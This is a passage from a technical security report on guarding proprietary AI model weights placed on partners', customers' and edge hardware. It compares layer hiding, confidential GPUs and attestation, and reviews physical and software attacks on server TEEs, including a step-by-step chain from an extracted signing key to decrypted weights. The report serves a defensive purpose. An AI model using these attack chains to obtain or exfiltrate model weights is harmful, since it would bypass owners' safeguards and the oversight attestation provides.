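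Using the design with a secret backbone would expose the backbone to whoever controls the GPU. Suppose a developer adapts its frontier model for a bank, keeps an adapter with 0.2% of the weights in the TEE and puts the other 99.8% on the bank's GPU. The bank could not copy the adapter, but it would have the frontier model as it was before the adaptation. The usual test would not detect this, because it measures how well a surrogate performs the private task. A surrogate might score no better than the black-box baseline on the bank's task and still have all the general ability that made the model valuable.

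TEESlice therefore suits a company, such as a hospital supplier with unusual training data, whose main asset is what it added to an open model. A frontier developer could also use it to sell an improved open model, but would be keeping its own model in-house.

### How hard is it to rebuild missing layers?

The remaining option is to hide some layers and leave the rest exposed. This fails on fine-tuned models because the thief replaces the hidden layers with public weights. If the model has no public ancestor, the thief has to train the missing layers from scratch.

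Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, tested this on language models with 1.3 to 70 billion weights. They wanted to let customers fine-tune the exposed layers on their own data without letting them copy the whole model. Although the models were public, the attacker treated the hidden layers as unknown, replaced them with random weights and trained the result on about 51,000 of the original model's answers. The test is therefore a fair simulation of an attack on a model with no public ancestor.

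The table shows how much of the victim's performance the copy recovered when the attacker retrained all the layers, averaged over 16 benchmarks.

| Model | Last layer hidden | First layers hidden | Every layer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 77.9% | 21.9% (2 of 80 layers) | 22.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.5% | 25.3% (1 of 32) | 25.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.7% | 22.5% (1 of 32) | 22.8% |
| Phi-2, 2.7B | 88.9% | 23.9% (2 of 32) | 22.4% |

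Hiding the last layer, as DarkneTZ does, fails even without a public ancestor. When the attacker used 500,000 examples instead of 51,000, the copy of Llama 2 7B recovered 96.9% of the original's performance. Huang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which researchers recovered a language model's final-layer weights using only its output scores.

Hiding the first layers worked far better. It held the copy to about the same level as hiding the whole model, and using 500,000 examples raised the figure for Llama 2 7B only from 25.3% to 25.8%. Hiding two of 80 layers would put 2.5% of the layers' arithmetic in the TEE, within the few percent that a TEE can practically do. Because the layers are adjacent, data has to leave the TEE only once per token. A server has enough memory for this, but on a phone, one layer of Llama 2 7B takes about 400 MB at 16 bits per weight, more than six times the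 secure memory that makers usually set aside.

#### Why the comparison with full shielding is weak

The figures in the last column are low because the attacker trained a language model from random weights on 51,000 examples. The resulting model recovered 0.06% of Llama 2 70B's score on GSM8K and none of its score on two tests of factual knowledge. Its 22.8% average comes largely from multiple-choice questions, where guessing earns points. A real thief facing a fully shielded model would start from an open-weight model and do much better. An attack that only matches this baseline has failed, but its failure does not show that the exposed 97.5% of the weights is useless.

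The attack may also have failed because of how Huang's group trained the missing layers. In one version, the attacker saw the hidden layers' output vectors and trained replacements to imitate them directly. Two layers of Llama 2 70B have about 1.7 billion weights, and each vector has 8,192 numbers. At one vector per token, about 210,000 tokens give as many equations as unknown weights, and 51,000 examples contain many more tokens than that. Such equations are hard to solve, and having enough of them does not guarantee a solution, but the count suggests that the attacker had enough information and lacked a good method for using it.

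Random weights are also a poor starting point, because a random layer feeds noise to every layer above it. Each layer of a language model adds its result to its input and passes on the sum, so a thief could instead start a missing layer at zero, which lets the input through unchanged, and train from there. This might make a missing middle layer much easier to replace, but it might help less with the first layers, which prepare the input for everything else.

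#### Which layers should the owner hide?

The best layers to hide differ between models. With Llama 2 7B, hiding any single layer before about the fourteenth kept the copy near 20%. With Phi-2, only hiding the first pair of layers gave strong protection. With OPT-350M, a much smaller model, hiding the middle layers worked best.

Huang and colleagues offer a way to choose which layers to protect without running the attack for every option. The owner replaces the candidate layers with random weights and measures how badly the model then predicts text. On four models with 1.3 to 7 billion weights, this score correlated strongly with the attack's success (−0.92 to −0.98), but on OPT-350M the correlation was only about −0.3. Because the score is based on random weights, it may not predict the success of an attack that starts from better ones.

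They also give a mathematical argument for hiding early layers. It assumes an infinitely deep network made only of attention steps and treats the thief's replacement layer as a random draw. Real models have finitely many layers and do much of their computation in feed-forward steps, so the argument doesn't show how much data or computing power a thief would need to rebuild a real layer.

#### What a frontier thief could spend

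The largest attack used half a million examples, which is very little for a competitor or a state that has stolen 97.5% of a frontier model. The thief has avoided most of the cost of training and could spend a small part of the savings on recovering the missing layers. It could also collect the hidden layers' outputs for as long as it has the machine. No experiment has tested layer hiding against an attacker with that much money, or on a model with more than 70 billion weights.

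An owner who relies on hidden layers is also betting that future research won't make them easier to rebuild. If somebody finds a better way next year to rebuild the first two layers, it will work on every copy already delivered.

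## Does secure hardware hold against someone who has the machine?

Schemes that hide layers, use masks or run the whole model in a confidential GPU all depend on a TEE keeping secrets from the person who has the computer. In autumn 2025, researchers broke that protection on Intel and AMD server processors in three attacks, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. None of the attacks read weights out of a GPU, but two extracted the key a processor uses to prove that it is genuine. A thief with that key may be able to get the weights without attacking the GPU.

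### Three attacks on server memory

In each attack, the researchers placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and a memory module. Server TEEs encrypt whatever they write to these modules, so the board handles only ciphertext.

| Attack | Hardware broken | Access needed | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | Physical | Under $1,000 | The key that signs SGX attestation reports |
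| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Limited physical access | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with the newer DDR5 memory | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | The key that signs SGX and TDX reports, and signing keys from a program in an AMD confidential virtual machine |

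The WireTap group could build its board from second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Chuang, Seto and colleagues write in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, and that a hobbyist can assemble their own version with tweezers and a soldering iron. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM, a 2024 attack, with software fixes. The later Battering RAM attack cannot easily be fixed because the weakness is in the hardware, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works.

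The attacks are also quick. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts WireTap at under 45 minutes and TEE.fail at about 15. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts TEE.fail at three minutes and lists a further requirement, that the attacker compromise the core of the operating system. A customer attacking its own server already controls the operating system, and the difference between three and 15 minutes hardly matters to it.

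### Why encrypted memory leaks

These processors use deterministic encryption, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext both times. If a program stores only a 0 or a 1 at an address, an observer sees just two ciphertexts there. Once the observer works out which one stands for 1, they can read everything the program later writes to that address without learning the encryption key.

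An observer can attack signing software in a similar way, because the software processes its secret key in small pieces that can each take only a few values. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key by watching the software produce a single signature.

The older SGX on personal computers changed the encryption with every write, so writing the same data twice produced different ciphertext. Chuang's group attributes the newer, weaker method to Intel's effort to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of a few hundred megabytes. The change that let SGX hold a large language model therefore also made these attacks possible.

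Weights are much harder to read this way than signing keys. The cipher encrypts 16-byte blocks, each holding eight 16-bit weights. There are 2¹²⁸ possible blocks, so an observer could not compile a useful list matching ciphertexts to weights. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the method as one for data with few possible values. However, reading the weights directly is not the main worry.

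### From a stolen key to the weights

An owner normally releases the decryption key for its weights only after checking signed reports from the processor and the GPU. Both checks can succeed when no protected machine is involved:

1. The attacker extracts the signing key from a processor it owns. Chuang's group did this on a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date.
2. The attacker writes a report stating that the owner's approved software is running in a TDX virtual machine, and signs it with the stolen key.
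3. It adds a genuine report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer.
4. The owner's server finds both signatures valid and sends the decryption key.
5. The attacker decrypts the weights on an ordinary machine.

The GPU's own keys stay secret throughout. But the processor's report is supposed to show that trustworthy software controls the GPU. If that report is false, a genuine GPU report proves only that a genuine GPU exists somewhere.

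Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the first three steps and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running programs with no TEE protection. They attacked two applications built with a toolkit called dstack, one that hosts code notebooks and one that provides a front end for a language model. They did not attack an owner's key server or obtain proprietary weights. But a key server that relies on the same reports would accept the same forgeries, so the last two steps require little speculation.

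One stolen key can sign any number of reports, and the WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that anyone with an extracted key could pose as genuine SGX hardware. An attacker can therefore extract a key in private, from a server it has bought, and then approach the model's owner over the network. The attacker still needs a copy of the encrypted weights and a way to reach the key server, which a customer has by design and an outsider would have to obtain.

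TEE.fail did not extract AMD's attestation key. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that Intel's SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can reach them. For a short time, this gave owners a reason to prefer AMD processors.

### Attacks disclosed in 2026

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) described a software-only method for extracting the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. A chip derives its attestation keys from this secret, so a firmware update probably cannot restore trust in a chip whose secret has leaked.

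Two other attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP also work without physical access:

- *Mior* (2026), released in September, interferes with the way data travels inside the processor while the protections are being set up. The start-up checks pass, but important protections are missing. Whoever controls the host can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports.
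- *SKYFALL* recovers data that a confidential virtual machine has left in the processor's cache. It requires privileged software on the host. AMD has assigned the flaw an official vulnerability number.

Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, summed up the earlier results by saying that TEEs withstand a compromised operating system but fall to cheap physical attacks. On AMD's processors, protection against a compromised operating system now depends on which flaws the operator has patched. Software flaws are still a smaller problem for an owner than physical attacks, because makers can often repair them and attestation normally shows whether a machine has the repair.

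The year's main physical attack, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), was also released in September. It uses parts costing $159 to make selected writes to DDR5 memory disappear, so the processor reads the old data as though it were new. The old data still decrypts correctly because server TEEs do not check that data is current, a property known as freshness. The attacker needs one short visit to install the hardware, and control of the host's software.

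On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester's group switched another user's confidential virtual machine into debug mode and copied its memory in plain text. They then restored the original settings, so the victim's attestation showed no change. This attack works in TDX's default mode but not in an optional mode with stronger integrity checks. In both modes, the group could also start their own virtual machine and give it the fingerprint of an approved one. The genuine processor signs the false report, so the attacker doesn't have to steal a key.

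According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers consider DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system, whereas earlier attacks only read data from it. They have published the code and the design of the board used in the attack, so others can repeat it without redoing the research.

#### A genuine report from the wrong machine

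Attestation can also fail even when every key is safe. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on a study of attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted network connection. The research group, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, found that an attacker can silently divert a connection from the intended server to a compromised one. The group tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from relaying a report.

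Attestation identifies the software but does not show where the machine is. A model's owner could therefore send the decryption key to approved software on a genuine chip without knowing that the chip is in a thief's laboratory with an interposer attached.

### Has anyone read weights out of protected memory?

Weights pass through two kinds of memory on a confidential GPU server, and the risks differ.

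While the model loads, its weights and the key that decrypts them are in the confidential virtual machine's memory, on ordinary modules beside the processor. A model that runs entirely on the processor stays in that memory the whole time. DDRop copied this kind of memory in plain text, so it could probably obtain the weights or the key, though De Meulemeester and colleagues do not report trying it on a language model. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights by observing ciphertext. If the timeline is correct, weights can leak indirectly even though nobody can compile a list of their encrypted blocks.

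Once loaded, the weights are in the GPU's memory, which the H100 does not encrypt. *CloakLM* states that Blackwell GPUs do not encrypt theirs either, so only access rules protect the weights from software. The weights are safer from physical attack there than in the CPU's memory, because the GPU's memory is inside the chip's package and not on a removable module.

To reach it, someone would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, which Gu and colleagues describe as technically difficult and very likely to destroy the chip. That would deter a hobbyist, but a well-funded group could afford to ruin many GPUs while learning how to do it.

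*GPUBreach* (2026) obtained a language model's weights from the GPU memory of a running inference server. It used Rowhammer, which disturbs stored bits by repeatedly accessing nearby memory, to gain read access to everything on the GPU. The attack shows that a GPU's access rules can fail, which matters more when the data they protect is unencrypted.

But the attack is described for a desktop or workstation GPU on which the attacker can already run programs. On a confidential GPU that runs only the owner's approved software, an attacker would first have to break into the virtual machine. There is no known published case of someone reading weights from a confidential GPU's memory. The weakness researchers have demonstrated is in the processor beside the GPU.

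### What outsiders can check in NVIDIA's design

The lack of a published attack on a confidential GPU is only modest evidence that the GPU is secure, because outsiders can inspect so little of it. Gu and colleagues list three obstacles: NVIDIA publishes overviews but no full specification, most of the relevant software and firmware is closed, and the design adds new protections to many older components.

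Even basic facts are uncertain, such as which of the chip's small security processors handles attestation. NVIDIA's engineers named one in a conference talk, but the company named another in its patents. Gu's group couldn't establish which account is right, though it concluded that the choice doesn't affect security because both processors are inside the protected area.

The group identified six routes by which data moves between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU:

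| Route | What the group found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Contents encrypted; bookkeeping exposed and open to change |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Data encrypted; timing reveals something about size |
| Reports of memory errors | Reports encrypted; a buffer pointer exposed |
| Memory shared automatically between processor and GPU | Some control signals unprotected |
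| Wiping of freed memory | Some control signals unprotected |
| Ordinary computing work through NVIDIA's CUDA software | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The first five findings are flaws an owner would want NVIDIA to fix, but none gives an attacker the weights. The last finding matters most because it concerns the route that a language model's weights and prompts normally take. Later measurements by Asad and Grunseid indicate that bulk data on this route is encrypted, but they did not examine the control signals.

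Data crossing the link to the GPU is protected against replay, unlike data in the server's main memory. The GPU's copying hardware uses a counter that changes with every encrypted message, so if someone records a message and plays it back later, it fails the integrity check.

Gu's group tested one H100 at a time and had no access to the multi-GPU mode, so its findings do not cover encrypted NVLink or Blackwell.

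### What the makers promise

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the attacks work. In its notice, Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected by TEE.fail, but says it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP was never meant to stop physical attacks.

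NVIDIA's position is less clear. Gu and colleagues write that its design should withstand an attacker who taps the link between processor and GPU, replaces firmware or physically removes a GPU, but doesn't cover one who opens the chip package. They also write that the design inherits the assumptions of the processor's TEE, and Intel and AMD say their TEEs don't cover an interposer on the memory. An attacker can therefore steal the weights through the processor's memory even if the GPU's link resists tampering.

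The makers' decision to exclude attackers with physical access is defensible for the use they had in mind, where a bank rents servers from a cloud company that guards its own buildings. It is much harder to defend when confidential computing is described, as it usually is, as protection even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the servers. Attackers with physical access matter most to an owner who sends weights to a customer, because the customer has the machine.

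#### Is better hardware coming?

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so these machines will remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use. AMD's Zen 5 processors have a feature that hides ciphertext from the host's software, but TEE.fail got around it by reading the ciphertext from the memory connection.

In October 2026, Intel announced that it would drop SGX after its coming Diamond Rapids processors and focus on TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* lists trusted connections to devices and encryption that resists quantum computers among the additions to TDX. Trusted connections should tie a GPU more closely to its virtual machine. Neither addition makes memory encryption change with each write or checks that the data in memory is current. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it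 unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix, partly because the older version of SGX, which resisted these attacks, was too slow to keep.

### Partitioning relies on the same hardware

Most designers of partitioning schemes assume that the TEE is secure and ask only what the exposed part reveals, so their schemes fail if the TEE does. The owner of a partitioned model also has to send the secret part to a distant machine, and relies on attestation to decide whether to release it. A thief who forged an attestation report would receive TEESlice's private adapters, or the hidden orders, less than one megabyte in total, that protect Llama 3 8B under TransLinkGuard. The thief would already have the rest of the model from the GPU.

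An attacker may not need a forged report. Chuang's group also extracted a private key directly from an application's enclave on Secret, a blockchain network, and used it to obtain the network's master key. Nobody appears to have tried this on the masks of a partitioned model, but an observer would have many chances to extract a mask that the TEE uses for every token.

Partitioning may be more vulnerable to an interposer than a confidential GPU is. It keeps its secrets permanently in the processor's memory, which these attacks target, while a confidential GPU keeps the weights inside its own package once they have loaded.

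A small secret part could have been an advantage because it would fit in the older SGX, which has stronger memory encryption. TEESlice needed at most 64 MB for image networks, which is small enough, but no large language model would fit. Intel has discontinued SGX on personal computers, however, so a model owner can't plan a new product around it.

The 2025 and 2026 interposers were built for servers, and De Meulemeester and colleagues say that users of ordinary laptops and phones don't need to worry about DDRop. This is not evidence that a phone's TEE would protect weights from the phone's owner, because the phone prototypes described earlier assume an attacker who uses only software.

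### Can guards make up for the hardware?

The usual reply to physical attacks is that nobody can attach an interposer to a server they cannot reach. According to the Ritual developer's post, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would have to bring in equipment, fit it to a running system and leave without anybody noticing or talking about it later. These are real obstacles, and they make an otherwise cheap attack harder to carry out.

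De Meulemeester and colleagues list who could still carry out a physical attack: technicians and contractors with access to the racks, anyone who can tamper with memory modules before delivery, and governments that can compel access. DDRop requires physical access only once, after which the attacker works entirely through software.

The Ritual developer worries more about legal compulsion than about burglary. In 2023 the US government issued over 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to disclose the demand. The developer suggests that such a letter could force a chip maker to hand over the root keys of its processors, but calls this speculative, and a demand for records probably would not cover root keys. The broader concern is still sound, because a guarded building offers little protection against the government of the country it stands in.

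#### Checking whose machine it is

Guards help only if the owner's key server can distinguish a guarded machine from an unguarded one, which ordinary attestation doesn't allow. According to the post, a report from a Google confidential virtual machine contained no signature from Google, so anyone could run the same published firmware on their own TDX server and produce a report that looked the same. Microsoft's Azure does add a provider signature.

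TEE Anchor, which Sakurai proposed in September 2026, supplies this missing check for any organisation. Every server processor with a TEE has a unique, unchangeable identifier. The organisation that runs the machines signs a certificate for each identifier, and the model owner's server then does two things before it releases a key:

1. It verifies the attestation report in the usual way and reads the processor's identifier from it.
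2. It checks that the organisation has signed a certificate for that identifier and has not withdrawn it.

Suppose a cloud company's list of certified processors includes processor B but not processor A, and a thief who owns A has extracted its signing key. The thief can forge any report, but the chip maker's certificate ties the stolen key to A, so the report fails the check against the list. To pass, the thief would need the key of a listed processor, and those are under guard. The same check catches most diverted connections, because the machine at the other end would also have to be on the list.

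The check added about 5 milliseconds for Intel's TEEs, and everything took under 10 milliseconds, far less than the time it takes to load a model. Sakurai tested Arm's CCA on emulated hardware because no real chips were available. Sakurai works for Acompany, which has a confidential computing laboratory.

Several alternatives exist:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
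| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that runs servers | Proposed only recently |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel processors only |
| AMD's VLEK | Cloud companies registered with AMD | AMD processors, and apparently only cloud companies |
| Proof of Cloud | A group of independent organisations | Costly checks, including visits to the machine, and a majority vote |

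The Ritual developer found that every blockchain network that responded publicly to the attacks either already restricted who could run its machines or began to do so afterwards, rather than admitting anyone with a valid attestation report. These networks had money at stake and a strong ideological preference for open membership, so their restrictions are good evidence that people who depend on attestation no longer consider it sufficient on its own.

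TEE Anchor certifies processors but not GPUs. This is probably enough if the processor has not been compromised, since the approved software then communicates with the GPU directly and can reject it if its attestation report fails verification. An owner could also keep a list of approved GPUs, since each GPU has its own permanent identity.

An endorsement cannot protect a listed machine from the organisation that runs it. Sakurai explicitly leaves out supply-chain tampering and attackers with physical access to certified machines. A rogue administrator could also use a software attack such as *Mior* on an unpatched server, and the processor's identifier would still be on the list. The owner now has to trust the organisation that guards the chip instead of the chip itself, which is reasonable when that organisation is a large cloud company with a reputation to lose. If the machine is in a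 customer's basement, the owner would be relying on the customer to vouch for it.

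## What this means for partners, customers' premises and edge devices

Today's secure hardware protects weights best when someone trustworthy guards the machine. A cloud partner can provide guards. A customer hosting the machine on its own premises would be both the guard and a potential attacker, and a phone has no guards. The table applies the earlier findings to these three cases.

| Deployment | Likely attacker | Hardware available | Best protection on offer | Main risk that remains |
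|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier weights in a partner's data centre | The partner's staff, intruders, governments | The newest confidential GPUs | Whole model in confidential GPUs, on listed machines in a guarded building | An insider or a state with brief physical access |
| Proprietary model on a customer's server | The customer or its staff | Confidential GPUs, if the customer buys them | Whole model in a confidential GPU, with software that the customer cannot log in to | The customer can attack the machine in private |
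| Small model on a phone, vehicle or robot | Whoever owns or steals the device | Usually TrustZone, with little secure memory | Whole model in TrustZone if the device maker cooperates, otherwise encryption and masking | One opened device exposes the weights on all of them |

### Frontier weights in a partner's data centre

Frontier developers already run their best models on other companies' machines. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026), OpenAI trained and served GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs in Oracle's cloud. NVIDIA reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was also using Google Cloud for some of its most demanding work, including ChatGPT. Blackwell GPUs have a confidential mode, but neither account makes clear whether OpenAI turns it on.

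NVIDIA launched its confidential bare-metal option for this kind of deployment on October 21, 2026, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). NVIDIA also extended confidential computing to racks of 72 Grace Blackwell GPUs, and Google is adding support on its A4X Max machines, which OpenAI uses. Asad and Grunseid measured 183 GB of memory per B200, and at that capacity 72 GPUs would hold about 13 terabytes. Memory should then no longer be an obstacle for frontier weights if one model can span the whole rack in confidential mode.

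With the weights encrypted everywhere outside the TEE, the decryption key becomes an obvious target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and a frontier developer, compares three places for the service that holds the key:

- **The owner's account at the same cloud company.** This is the most convenient choice. But someone who takes over the owner's administrator account can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE at all.
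- **A machine that the owner runs elsewhere.** A stolen cloud account is then not enough. The owner has to secure the key service and get the checking of attestation reports right, which is difficult engineering.
- **Inside the TEE.** The key never leaves the protected area, as RAND's two highest security levels require. Some TEEs have no permanent storage for a key, however, so the program that holds it may have to run without interruption.

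Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server has to load a particularly risky model. This causes little disruption, because the weights stay in GPU memory once loaded, and it means a thief with a forged attestation report could use it only during short periods. For models that need the two highest levels, they consider keeping the weights in protected hardware from the start of training, so that even the developer's staff could not read them. The paper describes a design and is not evidence that Anthropic runs its models this way.

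Apple has described a working system with further safeguards. In June 2026 it announced that Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests too demanding for a phone, would also run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple does not rely solely on confidential computing. Apple also keeps a ledger of every machine in the fleet, to which entries can be added but not removed. For components that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two roots of trust (the built-in secrets behind a chip's signature) from independent vendors.

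These measures protect users' data, but a model owner could also use them to protect weights. A thief with a signing key from an Intel processor would still need a machine on the ledger and a way past the second vendor's check. The second check protects less against the partner if the partner makes the chip it relies on. Apple's system uses Google's Titan security chip, so an owner worried about Google's staff would want a second root of trust from another vendor.

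The most serious remaining risk is that a technician, or a government with power over the partner, gains access to a listed machine. Confidential GPUs and guards make stealing the weights this way much harder than copying a file, but they do not meet the SL5 draft's standard for the most capable models. A developer that uses a partner anyway accepts that risk in return for computing capacity.

### A proprietary model on a customer's server

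Google is one frontier developer that sells its model for use on customers' premises. Shirodkar (2025) announced in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* that Gemini would run on Google Distributed Cloud, which Google manages in the customer's building. Customers can connect the system to Google or keep it air-gapped, with no link to outside networks. The US government has authorised the air-gapped version for Secret and Top Secret work.

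Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on this system in August 2025, with confidential computing supported on both CPUs and GPUs (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In April 2026, NVIDIA still described Gemini on Blackwell GPUs as a preview. The cloud company Cirrascale began offering Gemini in its own data centres that month (StorageNewsletter, *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud*, 2026).

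The companies' announcements focus on customer data. Shirodkar's post mentions confidential computing only where an NVIDIA executive praises its privacy and security, and NVIDIA promises that prompts and fine-tuning data stay encrypted. The most direct statement about the weights comes from Driggers of Cirrascale, a reseller, in an article reposted on longform.social. Driggers said that the model is what matters most to Google, so it has to arrive under confidential computing. According to Driggers, the machine holds the model in memory, not on a hard drive, and turns itself off if anyone intrudes, which erases the model. A reseller's description is weaker evidence than a technical document from Google would be.

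Turning the machine off should stop someone who steals the server or opens it while it is running. It would do less against a customer who fits an interposer while the power is off and then starts the machine normally, unless the case also detects being opened. An air-gapped server also cannot fetch the model or the key from Google after a restart, so both presumably come from equipment on the site, and Google cannot withhold the key when it learns of a new attack.

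Some of these customers can guard a server better than others. A site cleared for Top Secret work has vetted staff and controlled entrances, which makes it more like a partner's data centre than a hospital basement. But its guards work for the customer, so they would not stop an attack the customer ordered.

#### Building the system on standard parts

Other owners can follow NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a design for running proprietary models on infrastructure that customers operate. Each job runs in its own small confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA warns that the design does not cover flaws in the application. These flaws matter more on a customer's server because the customer can send the program any input and keep trying. A bug that let a request read the program's memory could expose the weights even if the hardware were genuine and the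 software approved.

The customer needs protection too, since software it cannot log in to might send customer data to the model's owner. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting both sides inspect the source code and then build the program separately. If the build process is reproducible, both get identical files, and neither has to trust the other's copy.

Vendors' lists of remaining risks can understate the threat from physical attacks. The DDRop attack needed $159 of parts and one short visit, but Cohere's *Security Model*, which covers prompt privacy on the company's confidential GPU service, lists the residual risk as "deep physical access" and gives power measurements and chip probing as examples.

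A model's owner could reduce the risk by supplying the server and certifying its processor before delivery, as in TEE Anchor, although the customer could still attack the delivered machine. In September 2026, OPAQUE, which works with NVIDIA on confidential computing, released an open standard for tying weights to approved hardware. However, the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

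### A small model on a phone, vehicle or robot

A company that ships a model inside a device should expect somebody to open the device. Wang and colleagues left physical attacks on memory out of their TrustZone design because TrustZone does not require memory encryption. On a phone without memory encryption, an attacker who can reach the connection between the processor and memory could read the weights directly, without the work on ciphertext that the server attacks require. Many attackers won't need a physical attack, because phone owners can often jailbreak their devices, which removes the maker's restrictions and exposes any model outside the secure world.

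Phone makers, unlike app developers, could build something like TZ-LLM into a product. Apple's post covers users' data on its servers, not the weights on its phones, so it does not show how hard those weights are to copy.

Apple limits what a thief could find on its devices by dividing the work between models. Dawson (2026), an industry analyst, counts five in the current generation, some on devices and others on servers, with the most demanding tasks run on the servers. Someone who takes an iPhone apart could get only the smaller models, but those may still be valuable. Dawson describes the whole family as distilled from Google's Gemini, meaning that developers trained smaller models to imitate a larger one. If so, a competitor could not rebuild them from a published model and a modest amount of data.

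Vehicle and robot makers choose their own chips, so they can require secure memory and a protected accelerator years before the product ships. They also have more reason to do so, because a driving model trained on a company's own recordings may not be derived from a public model, and the company cannot keep the valuable part on a server.

When the hardware offers nothing better, masking the weights still forces a thief to do more than copy a file. Masking them differently on every device, so that breaking one would not break the rest, could backfire. Collapse, the attack by Zhou and colleagues, compares four differently masked copies of the same weights, and a thief could get four copies by buying four phones.

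### Does any frontier developer rely on partitioning?

No frontier developer named here is known to use partitioning to protect its weights. The designs from Anthropic, Apple, Cohere and NVIDIA all put the whole model inside the protected area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider accelerators that lack a confidential mode, but they would attach the accelerator to the processor's TEE and block all other access to it. They add that this is not fully secure, because data would travel to the accelerator unencrypted.

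The lack of public evidence that companies split models this way does not show that none do. Laboratories publish little about how they guard weights, and one that relied on a secret way of disguising its weights would have a reason not to mention it. Saini and colleagues call partial shielding the "mainstream paradigm" for models on other people's hardware, but the systems they compare (ShadowNet, SLIP, Soter, TransLinkGuard and TSQP) come from research papers, so partitioning may be mainstream in research without companies having adopted it.

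### Imitating a model whose weights stay sealed

Even perfectly secure hardware would leave the model's answers exposed, and a competitor can train a surrogate model on them, which is a form of distillation. Apple's models show how useful distillation can be when the owner of the larger model cooperates. In their September advisory, the US agencies alleged hostile distillation involving billions of tokens.

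Limits on outgoing data, which make it slow to copy weights, hardly affect imitation. RAND's example for a one-terabyte model lets out 50 GB a year. At four bytes per token, that is

50 billion bytes ÷ 4 ≈ 12.5 billion tokens per year

Even if the cap were cut to a tenth, 1.25 billion tokens could leave in a year. A thief would need many years to copy the weights through such a connection, but in one year a competitor could collect about as much text as the companies in the advisory are said to have taken.

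A sealed model on a customer's own server may be easier to imitate than one that the developer hosts. An air-gapped customer can query the model all day unseen. In the tests by Wang, Waqas and Smith, a confidential H100 running Mistral 7B produced 1,239 tokens per second. At that rate:

1,239 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 107 million tokens per day

The customer would have a billion tokens in a little over nine days, and the only expense would be running the machine. Model owners can build a request limit into the approved software, and attestation would confirm that the customer is running that version. But a limit low enough to hinder imitation of the model would also restrict customers who have a lot of legitimate work.

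Stronger privacy makes imitation harder to spot in the cloud as well. Cohere designed its encrypted service so that its staff cannot read prompts or answers. The operator of such a service can still see the timing and size of requests, but not whether a customer is asking the systematic questions that someone copying the model would ask.

Imitating a model is more limited than stealing it. A surrogate learns mainly what the competitor thought to ask about, and the competitor has to supply a base model and pay for training. Owners can make imitation less efficient by returning only text, without the probability scores for each token, and by withholding intermediate reasoning. Sealing the weights in expensive hardware is therefore worth most when the original can do much more than a surrogate trained on its answers, and it protects little when the surrogate would be nearly as good.

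### The same protection for two different models

Suppose an owner puts a model on a confidential GPU in a customer's building. In one case, the model is a public 8-billion-parameter model that the owner fine-tuned on private data. In the other, it is a frontier model. The following figures are assumptions for illustration:

- Building an equivalent of the fine-tuned model would cost a competitor $500,000, mostly for data and experts' time.
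- Building an equivalent of the frontier model would cost $1 billion. This is roughly what follows from GPT-4's reported $78 million if costs then grew for three years at 2.4 times a year, the rate that VentureBeat attributes to the research group Epoch AI: 78 × 2.4³ ≈ 1,080.
- An attack costs $250,000 and succeeds half the time. Nearly all of this pays for specialists and a practice server, since the interposer itself is cheap.
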